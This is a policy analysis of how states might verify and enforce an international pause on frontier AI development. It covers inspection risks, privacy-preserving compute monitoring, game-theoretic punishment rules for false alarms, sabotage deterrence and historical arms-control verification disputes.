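Outsiders can count large clusters of AI chips, as they could battleships, without learning much about the work the chips do. Most of that work is harder to verify, as aircraft production was in the 1930s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. In a data centre, the same chips may serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the difference reliably, and some of what they would see is extremely valuable.

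Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most dangerous thing to expose because a spy who copies them has the model, while one who learns how a missile works still has to build it. In Gan's example, an inspection that leaked the weights would erase the leader's six-month advantage. If any lead were decisive, the leak would also eliminate the response window that inspections depend on.

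An inspector who reads training code to check for banned methods may remember what they read, so an algorithm can leak even if no file leaves the building. Such a leak could weaken the punishment for cheating. In Gan's example, the leader would no longer have a reason to restart the race if the rival learned enough to push the leader's expected share of control below a third.

Military work may be the hardest to inspect, since a rival could learn something even from the amount of computing an army uses. But exempting it would create a large loophole. If a country could keep 5 per cent of its research chips away from inspectors, the square-root rule implies that a secret programme could run at about 22 per cent of normal speed. Over 36 months, that adds up to eight months of normal progress.

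Plan A would require a good deal of access. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections. Sites that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove what code they run. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Astral Codex Ten compares these rules to those for addictive medicines, which most people hardly notice, and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few per cent. That is a reasonable reply to people who fear surveillance by their own government, but it is less reassuring for a defence ministry, because the rules for medicines don't give a foreign rival the power to shut down pharmacies.

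### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Engineers hope to repeat the success of the missile sensor. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used do not include a model's weights, training data or code. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitoring system in which the owner keeps the full record of its chips' work and gives inspectors only signed fingerprints of it. The fingerprints prevent the owner from changing the record later. Inspectors then pick random parts of the record for the owner to feed into a secure computer, which produces a report in a format both sides agreed in advance.

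Zero-knowledge proofs can mathematically convince an inspector that a statement is true, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* sets out a design for large training runs and lists thirteen open problems to solve before anyone could use it. The design also needs a trusted device to observe the network, so inspectors would still need access to the building.

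Outside evaluators of AI companies already face a mild version of the problem, since they often see little of how a model was developed. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described ways to audit a model without the developer having to hand it over. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything but report only whether a state was complying. Both governments would have to trust this third party, and a government may not do so if it suspects that some inspectors are spies.

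All these methods aim to reduce how much a rival learns at each level of accuracy. If they work, they widen the gap between the access that assurance requires and the access that is safe. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because it can also improve espionage. There is already some evidence of this for AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which magnetic readings from a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network running on it. So a power reading that seems harmless today may expose more as analysts learn to interpret it.

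Making verification more accurate also increases the exposure. Rahman and Tajdari expect a real monitor to improve on their results by adding readings from the chips' processing cores, their connections and the power supply of whole racks. Each addition would make training harder to disguise, but a rival could also learn more from it about how the training was done. More detailed readings can also slow a program down. One method they cite for taking such readings adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to a program's running time.

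A low false-alarm rate protects secrets as well as the agreement. When a privacy-preserving monitor flags an honest data centre, the owner may have to clear its name by revealing the code that the monitor was designed to protect. A government might accept this once during a pause, but if it happened every month, the government would suspect its rival of using the alarms to spy, and it would probably be right to worry.

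The secure computer at the centre of such a system creates a similar difficulty, because it must report accurately to the inspectors and reveal nothing else. The inspectors may suspect that a computer built by the owner hides violations, and the owner may suspect that one built by the inspectors sends out secrets. Letting both sides examine the design and choose a machine at random from a batch would help, but a government would still have to believe that its own experts could find anything the other side had hidden.

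None of these methods can find undeclared chips. To find them, inspectors need satellite images, informants and visits to suspicious buildings, some of which will turn out to be arms factories or intelligence offices. This is the part of verification where detection is least certain and a state has the best reasons to keep inspectors out.

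## Responding to alarms that may be false

A long pause will probably produce false alarms, and governments will have to respond before they know which alarms are false. In most of the calculations so far, any finding ended the pause and started an open race. Under that rule, if there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter, two honest states have only a 54 per cent chance of completing 36 months. Ignoring doubtful alarms would preserve the pause, but a potential cheater would soon count on being ignored. Economists who study cartels have worked out a compromise in which the parties respond to every alarm, but only for a limited time.

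### Why a cartel punishes honest members

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) describe firms that keep the price high by agreeing to sell less than they would in open competition. Each firm could earn more by secretly selling more than agreed. The others can see only the market price, not its sales, and the price could be low because someone cheated or because customers bought less. Economists call it imperfect public monitoring when all parties see the same noisy signal of past conduct but not the conduct itself.

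The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm sells only its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all start a price war, returning to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, and then resume the cartel. A firm that oversells earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger price and the length of the price war well, the risk outweighs the gain and nobody cheats. But weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger, and the firms then fight a price war even though they all know nobody has cheated.

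According to Green and Porter, the firms don't ignore the low price because, if they did, overselling would carry no risk and they would start to cheat. They can trust each other only because a low price leads to a price war. Once a price war has begun, no firm can gain by holding back alone, so each has a reason to take part.

In one illustration, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year, which takes up a fifth of its time. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In this model price wars sustain the cartel, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was collapsing.

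O'Neill doubted that a government would act on evidence it believed to be wrong. In the cartel model, the government has a reason to act anyway, because its rival's future compliance depends on its response. That reason is weaker if the governments can renegotiate. After an alarm, both would be better off skipping the punishment once. If each expects the other to agree to this, neither has much reason to fear an alarm. A treaty could reduce this problem by making the response automatic.

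### How long the punishment should last

We can apply the model to the pause by treating the illustrative payoffs in Gan's example as what each state gets every quarter: 2.5 (C) while both pause, 1.0 (R) while both race, and 3.2 (T) for a state that cheats while its rival complies. The chance of an alarm in a quarter is p when one state cheats and f when both comply. After an alarm, both states race for L quarters and then pause again. The discount factor, δ, is the value a government places on a payoff next quarter compared with the same payoff now.

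Let V be what the agreement is worth to each state, over and above an endless race. Each quarter of the pause adds C − R. If there is no alarm, the state still has V in the next quarter. If there is one, the state has to wait L quarters to get V back, which reduces its value to δ^L × V. So

V = (C − R) + δ(1 − f)V + δf × δ^L × V,

which gives

V = (C − R) / [(1 − δ) + δf(1 − δ^L)].

Green and Porter's equation for the value of a cartel has the same form.

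Cheating for one quarter gains T − C and raises the chance of an alarm from f to p. Each alarm costs the state δ(1 − δ^L)V. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

T − C ≤ δ(p − f)(1 − δ^L)(C − R) / [(1 − δ) + δf(1 − δ^L)].

Suppose that δ is 0.95, p is 50 per cent and f is 5 per cent. Cheating for a quarter gains 0.70, which the state has to weigh against the expected loss in the middle column:

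| Quarters of racing after an alarm | Expected loss from cheating for a quarter | Share of the gain from cooperation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.14 | 92% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 85% |
| 12 | 4.10 | 70% |
| For ever | 6.58 | 51% |

Racing for three months after an alarm is too little to deter cheating, but six months is enough. The first false alarm comes after five years on average. If the states respond to it by racing for six months, they lose that much of the pause and then resume it. If they race permanently instead, the deterrent is about nine times stronger than necessary, and they lose almost half of the agreement's value.

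Longer punishments can make up for weak detection. If monitors had only a 15 per cent chance of noticing cheating in a given quarter, eight quarters of racing after an alarm would still deter it, and the states would keep 76 per cent of the gain. If the chance were below about 10 per cent, even permanent racing would not deter it. Punishments must also be longer when false alarms are more common, because false alarms make the agreement less valuable and so leave a cheater with less to lose. If the chance of a false alarm were 20 per cent a quarter and the chance of noticing cheating were 50 per cent, the states would have to race for three quarters after each alarm, and would keep only 65 per cent of the gain.

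Here f is the chance each quarter that either state sets off a false alarm. If each state separately had a 5 per cent chance, the first false alarm would come after about two and a half years on average. Two quarters of racing would still deter cheating, but the states would keep 85 per cent of the gain instead of 92 per cent.

The parties could also make the agreement less tempting to break. Green and Porter cite Porter's result that a cartel does best if it sells slightly more than a monopoly would, because its members then need fewer or shorter price wars to deter cheating. For the same reason, a pause that allowed some research might survive false alarms better than a complete halt.

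A pause with a fixed end is harder to protect in this way, because no later punishment can deter cheating in the last quarter. If both governments expect cheating in that quarter, the threat of punishment also stops deterring cheating in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. The formula is therefore better suited to an agreement that the parties expect to keep renewing than to one that ends after exactly 36 months.

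### How one error becomes a chain of retaliation

The cartel can return to cooperation smoothly because every firm sees the same price and knows when the price war will end. Intelligence, by contrast, is often private. Suppose an American agency misreads a satellite image and concludes that China has started a secret training run. If the United States quietly resumes its own research, China sees an unprovoked breach.

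Tit-for-tat makes this situation worse. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. If the United States wrongly believes that China cheated this quarter, it races in the next one. China responds by racing in the quarter after that, while the United States, having seen China comply, goes back to pausing. The two then take turns retaliating until another error breaks the pattern or leaves them both racing.

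Suppose each state misreads the other's conduct 5 per cent of the time, in either direction. If x is the chance that a state complies this quarter, the chance that its rival complies in the next one is

0.95x + 0.05(1 − x).

Compliance starts at 100 per cent, falls to 64 per cent after three years and eventually approaches 50 per cent. A smaller error rate only slows the decline. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans 2021) reports the same fall from 100 to 50 per cent for two tit-for-tat players when errors are slight.

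Better detection can make this worse, because a chain of retaliation ends when one side fails to notice the other's latest move. In the long run, a state complies in a share

(1 − p) / (1 − p + f)

of quarters. With f at 5 per cent, that is 91 per cent if monitors detect half of all violations, but 50 per cent if they detect 95 per cent. If a state always notices retaliation, as it probably would when its rival openly restarts, cooperation eventually disappears.

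*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies. A generous player sometimes lets an apparent violation pass. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back. A player using the Pavlov strategy changes moves whenever the last round went badly. Wu and Axelrod tested these remedies with computer tournaments, simulations in which successful strategies spread, and theoretical analysis. They find that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, but that contrition is even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players who have. Researchers can repeat such contests with the program in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1993), which runs all 63 entries from his second tournament with an adjustable error rate.

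In the pause, forgiving some apparent violations at random would greatly increase long-run compliance. With p at 95 per cent and f at 5 per cent, forgiving a tenth of them would raise compliance from 50 to 76 per cent, and forgiving a third would raise it to 92 per cent. But forgiving a third would also weaken deterrence somewhat, because a cheater would face retaliation only about 63 per cent of the time.

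Contrition is less useful against false alarms. It works when a state broke the rules by accident, such as when a laboratory runs a forbidden experiment without permission, because the government can admit the mistake and accept the response. When the error is in the monitoring, the accused state has nothing to regret and sees the response as an unprovoked attack. Contrition would help in that case only if both sides shared a record of what happened, which would make the signal public again.

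### How people respond to errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on this problem, in which 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player could give up 2 points so that the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In most groups, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but not whether their partner's move was intentional.

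When the benefit was only 3 points, cooperation could not last in equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. In the groups where it could last, they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time. Rare errors did little harm to cooperation. With the largest benefit, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors and 82 per cent with an error rate of 1/16, but 59 per cent with a rate of 1/8.

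Errors also made people more patient. In the noisy games where cooperation could last, players kept cooperating 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in games without errors. After cooperation broke down, they returned to it in 18 to 33 per cent of rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without errors. Few used tit-for-tat. Players using the most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, and many then gave the partner another chance.

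Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could last, and the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection. Still, many players seemed to defect every time, including in games where this earned them little. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players had not learned how others were playing. A government might have even less chance to learn, since it may never take part in a second AI pause.

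The gain from cooperation in the pause, relative to the temptation to cheat, lies between the gains in the experiment's two most rewarding versions. But the experiment's games lasted only about eight rounds on average, and a player who overlooked a real defection lost a few cents and could respond in the next round. The results are therefore weak evidence about a contest in which one successful breakout might be irreversible.

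### When one breakout settles the contest

Suppose a state that cheats for a quarter without setting off an alarm gains permanent control and receives 3.2 in every later quarter. With p at 50 per cent and f at 5 per cent, the threat of two quarters of racing then fails to deter cheating, which is worth about 2.74 a quarter on average, while complying is worth only 2.37. Monitors would need to detect 91 per cent of attempts within the quarter for that threat to work. Even if the threat were permanent racing, they would need to detect 68 per cent, because a state that cheats successfully no longer has to fear punishment.

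A breakout that takes several quarters leaves some room for patience. Suppose each quarter of cheating again has a 50 per cent chance of setting off an alarm and each honest quarter a 5 per cent chance:

| Rule | Chance of a false restart in 36 months | Breakouts found within 12 months | Breakouts found within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after the first alarm | 46% | 94% | 75% |
| Restart after alarms in two successive quarters | 3% | 50% | 25% |

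If a restart is permanent, the patient rule deters a breakout only if the chance of detecting it is at least about 34 per cent. The rule meets this threshold at the start of Gan's example, when the response window is 12 months, but fails by month 24, when the window is under six months. The stricter rule would deter a breakout at both points, but it would end almost half of all pauses between honest states. The patient rule therefore makes sense early in a pause, but later only if the parties can check an alarm much faster.

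*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI competition but doesn't include false alarms in either of its versions. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the main version, each firm sees the other's capability exactly and immediately. In an extension, new models stay hidden for a fixed time, after which the rival sees their capability exactly.

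The length of this delay matters only when the danger is moderate. A cheater keeps the lead it builds up in secret, so the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, a six-month delay gives the cheater a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The firms cannot keep to a safe pace with any delay, however short, when the danger is low, but they can with a delay of any length when it is high enough.

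For moderate danger, Fudenberg and Koh use a trigger strategy in which a firm races for ever once it sees that its rival has cheated. Honest firms lose nothing under this strategy in their model, because they never set off the trigger. With false alarms, two honest states following the same rule would lose 49 per cent of the gain from cooperation in the quarterly example. Fudenberg and Koh recommend placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to shorten the delay in detecting cheating. That would help only if the evaluators' early judgements were accurate enough not to set off a race by mistake.

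### Responses in order of harm

A government that receives an alarm has other choices besides racing and doing nothing. It can start with responses that do little harm if the alarm is false and move to harsher ones as the evidence becomes stronger:

| Response | Harm if the alarm is false | Can the parties undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Staff time and perhaps a minor secret | Mostly |
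| Challenge inspection | Inspectors see valuable secrets | No, if the secrets leak |
| Partial suspension | Idle chips or a limited amount of extra research | Partly |
| Matching restart | Two honest states race | Only in part |
| Sabotage | Damaged equipment and possibly a war | No |

**Clarification** means asking the other state for an explanation. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 might be suitable. Suppose honest states can explain four in five false alarms, and cheaters can explain away one in five true ones. The probability of a false alarm each quarter then falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and the probability of detection from 50 to 40 per cent. Two quarters of racing are still enough to deter cheating, and the states keep 98 per cent of the gain from cooperation instead of 92. But a cheater may use the conversation to stall, so the treaty should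 set a deadline for an answer.

A **challenge inspection** is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Most treaties that allow one require a state to request it, which amounts to a public accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states have tended not to make the request when a great power backed the suspected violator. This reluctance could be a serious weakness in a pause between two great powers.

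Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. A monitoring network would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and companies could volunteer readings from their chips. Inspectors would also make routine visits and respond to requests from states. The proposal draws on records of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties almost always inspected each other. For AI, they want a new international organisation to carry out inspections instead, partly because a state would find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as political.

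An automatic trigger would also help a government that avoids looking for violations because it fears what it might find. But every false alarm would then lead to an inspection. If each of 50 honest sites had a 5 per cent chance of triggering an inspection each quarter, inspectors would make an average of ten unnecessary visits a year, and each could expose secrets. The proposal doesn't specify how sensitive the trigger should be. Inspectors could make the visits less insulting by mixing them with random ones and not saying which were which.

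The accused state might also refuse entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that other states could take it as a sign of cheating. Otherwise a cheater could block every challenge inspection. However, honest states may also refuse, so it would be safer to offer the accused another way to prove its innocence before treating the refusal as a breakout.

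Partial suspension could mean switching off the suspected chips while inspectors investigate. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, and assuming chips last five years, leaving 100,000 idle for a month would waste about $52 million, a small loss compared with an AI race. Suspension also gives inspectors more time, because the suspected programme cannot advance while its chips are off. But it would not stop work at a secret site elsewhere.

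Alternatively, the accuser could resume limited research, or the accused state could hand over some chips as compensation. Compensation has the advantage that the accuser gains what the accused loses. In the quarterly example, if each state had its own alarm, with the same values of p and f, a payment worth about 1.6 after each alarm would deter cheating. If false alarms were equally common on both sides, the payments would cancel out in the long run. But an accuser that profits from alarms has a reason to invent them, so a neutral body would have to decide when compensation was due.

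A **matching restart** lets the accuser resume AI development on the scale of the suspected violation. If a rival seems to be secretly using a quarter of its research chips, the accuser could restart with a quarter of its own. Green and Porter mention that a cartel could similarly make a price war longer when the price has fallen further. The accuser could stop once it catches up, as in one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it draws level and a leader who finds the danger too great waits for it. After a false alarm, however, the accuser may not be behind, and this rule could give it an unearned lead.

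A restart is also harder to reverse than a price war. A cartel can raise its price again, but researchers do not forget what they learned during the race. A catastrophe may also happen before the pause can resume. Suppose the 40 per cent risk of catastrophe from an open race in Gan's example were spread evenly over 36 months. Two quarters of racing would then carry a risk of about 8 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for two quarters of mutual restraint. Even a short race over a false alarm is therefore a serious harm.

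More drastic responses should require stronger evidence. In the earlier example, an inspection was worthwhile when the probability of cheating was at least 16 per cent, while a full restart required at least 79 per cent. A government that responded to every alarm in the same way would either inspect too rarely or restart too readily.

### Sabotage as punishment

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers can deter an attempt to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and could then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or model weights. If that failed, it could openly use cyberweapons against a data centre's cooling or power, and eventually bomb the building or threaten other targets.

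They mainly argue that this threat already exists and does not depend on long treaty negotiations. A data centre above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take years and cost far more. They regard a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret, and some states would break the agreement without the threat of force. If a breakout would be decisive, sabotage also has an advantage over a restart, because it can stop the cheater before it wins, while a restart only helps the victim catch up.

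Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that such threats could slow AI development with little cooperation. But they rate the risk of war as high, whereas they rate it as low for an internationally agreed halt, and they are uncertain whether the arrangement would be stable. States would need to see enough of each other's projects and be able to disrupt them. Both are probably possible while frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to keep AI models away from terrorists while being weak enough for rival governments to get in.

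Even careful governments could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a hidden attack can look like an ordinary fault. For the same reason, a state whose training run failed by accident might suspect sabotage and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. The rival would see only an unprovoked strike. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of escalation means and to build large data centres away from cities. These measures could limit the damage, but they would not show whether a particular failure was sabotage.

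The danger is greatest if a government fears losing more than it fears war. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that the attacker gets 2.0 for stopping a real breakout by sabotage and −12.5 for attacking an honest rival. Compared with waiting, a justified attack gains 1.4 and a mistaken one loses 15, so the government should attack only if it is at least 91 per cent sure. If it regards foreign domination as a disaster, with a payoff of −20, it should attack when it is only 41 per cent sure, even though the rival is then more likely to be honest than cheating.

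Supporters of sabotage therefore need accurate verification too. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they do not attack data centres that only serve customers. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project is acceptable. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn of preventive war, allow for "carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside cooperation.

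A joint off-switch would do less damage than an attack, because it could stop the suspected chips without destroying them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement through monitoring hardware. If the accused state had to approve, a cheater could refuse. If the accuser could act alone, it might shut down an honest rival by mistake or to gain an advantage. Requiring a neutral party to approve as well would reduce that danger, but that party would have to decide within the response window.

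## Verification errors in past arms control

Governments have had to respond to doubtful reports of violations since they first tried to limit nuclear weapons. Archives, confessions and better measurements have since shown which of those reports were true. Few of the false ones destroyed a treaty, though they would have under the simplest trigger strategy, in which any accusation ends cooperation.

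### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

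Washington had started higher. As Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain, American officials used to ask for 20 visits, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, their chance of catching at least one secret test would have been:

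| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

A single test would probably have escaped inspection under any of these quotas. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the table suggests that both proposed systems were fairly weak. The Kennedy administration thought eight to ten visits were enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The impasse also led game theorists, including Dresher and Maschler, to study how best to use a small quota of inspections.

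Khrushchev disliked allowing any inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July he withdrew the two or three visits he had offered, according to a telegram in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and underground testing became routine. The disagreement over inspections led to a weaker treaty, but the case is neither a false alarm nor a missed violation, because nobody had cheated or made an accusation.

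### The size of Soviet tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American monitors estimated the yields of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. They described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

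Monitors could detect repeated violations more reliably than a single one. If they had made an accusation only when a reading exceeded 300 kilotons, a state that carried out five tests at 300 kilotons would have had a 97 per cent chance of being accused, compared with 12 per cent for a state that carried out five at the legal limit. The Nixon and Ford administrations similarly expected to notice any sustained cheating, and they thought that an occasional oversized test would bring little military advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, an understanding that officials called the "whoops" clause.

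American seismologists systematically overestimated the size of Soviet tests because they had developed their formula from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries the waves better, so an explosion of the same size looks larger there. The problem had already appeared in 1965, when the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

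After the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitors reported several Soviet tests well above it. Their scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), this decision is why the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990.

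A hypothetical example shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose that Soviet rock doubled the apparent size of an explosion, and that analysts corrected for only half of this effect on seismologists' logarithmic scale. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like 212 kilotons on average. The chance of at least one reading above 300 kilotons in five such tests would rise from 12 to 59 per cent. Combining three independent kinds of seismic wave could have reduced the random error from a factor of 2 to about 1.5, but would not have removed a bias that all three shared.

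With the best available correction, some Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but only a few, no more than random error would produce. The accusation was therefore probably a false alarm. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site, so he was not a neutral observer. But he and van der Vink cite a series of reviews, including one by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, that found no technical basis for the accusation.

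In 1988 Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch the Americans demonstrate their preferred method of measuring yield, which uses an electrical cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The Washington Post reported that the cable measurements of the American explosion gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons. An American ambassador said that the yield was clearly legal and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, but American officials had been less willing to excuse high readings from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan.

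### Yellow rain and anthrax

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). Refugees had described a yellow rain that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found fungal toxins in a few samples. Other laboratories mostly could not confirm this, and the yellow spots turned out to be largely pollen, apparently from bee droppings. The US government has never withdrawn the charge, and some investigators still believe that attacks of some kind took place, but the accusation looks more like a false alarm than a correct finding.

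A second accusation was better founded. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a biological weapons plant, while Moscow blamed infected meat. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and had then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments missed most of this programme for more than a decade, and grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

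The convention gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. Chayes (2021) connects this gap to the failure of 1963. Talks on verifying bans on chemical and biological weapons also floundered, because satellites and other remote sensors could not show what was happening inside a laboratory and the two sides could not agree on visits.

In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, including yellow rain and Sverdlovsk. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, published a reply to each charge. O'Neill compared the two documents and classed both cases as disputes about facts. Six years or more after the events, well-informed Americans were therefore still arguing over the evidence for the Sverdlovsk charge, which was true, and the yellow rain charge, which was probably false.

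### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required each side to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that neither could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

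The accusation was correct. Soviet officials conceded in an internal note from December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Six months earlier, the CIA had worked out that the radar was there to close a gap in early warning, and that its builders had chosen a site near existing transport to save money. The radar was a violation, but a less alarming one than preparation for a nationwide missile defence.

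Even American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, called the Soviet radar a violation, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). Moscow offered compromises, such as international staff for the site, but Washington insisted on demolition. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle the station.

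The radar was the only one of the twelve charges on Reagan's list that both American groups accepted. By O'Neill's count, six of the others were disputes about facts, two about the wording of treaties and two about both. The last depended on a secret understanding between the two governments. One dispute over wording was whether a ban on "rapid" reloading of missile interceptors covered a new Soviet system. Better sensors could not have settled that, and an AI treaty that restricted "capabilities research" would invite similar arguments.

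### Iraq in 1991 and in 2003

Both kinds of error occurred in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors visited the sites Iraq declared and missed the secret programme it ran elsewhere. Baker notes that the same inspection system also failed to detect secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Its designers had concentrated on declared facilities, so it was weakest at detecting secret ones, which a cheater would prefer to use.

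Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The US government still believed Iraq was hiding some, and invaded in March 2003. The CIA's investigators confirmed the following year that this was a false alarm. The earlier missed violation had contributed to it by making it hard to believe that Iraq was complying. Suppose inspections catch 90 per cent of violations and have a 5 per cent false-alarm probability. After a clean result, an observer who had thought a violation 50 per cent likely should lower that to about 10 per cent, but one who had thought it 90 per cent likely should lower it only to about 49 per cent.

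### What happened after an accusation

| Case | Verdict today | What happened to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test yields | Probably a false alarm | Both sides observed it, and the US Senate approved it in 1990 |
| Yellow rain | Disputed, probably a false alarm | The convention survived |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | Correct finding | The convention survived |
| The wider Soviet biological programme | Missed violation | The convention survived |
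| Krasnoyarsk radar | Correct finding | The treaty survived until the US withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences |
| Iraq before 1991 | Missed violation | Inspectors later gained stronger powers |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | Correct finding | North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | False alarm | The US invaded |
| Russian missile under the INF Treaty, 2014 | Correct according to the US, denied by Russia | The US withdrew in 2019 |

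In four of the seven cases, the treaty survived the accusation, including two in which the accusation was probably wrong. Of the other three accusations, only the one against Iraq was clearly mistaken, and Iraq was too weak to deter the accuser. Inspectors correctly detected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, but the diplomacy that followed failed and the country eventually built a bomb.

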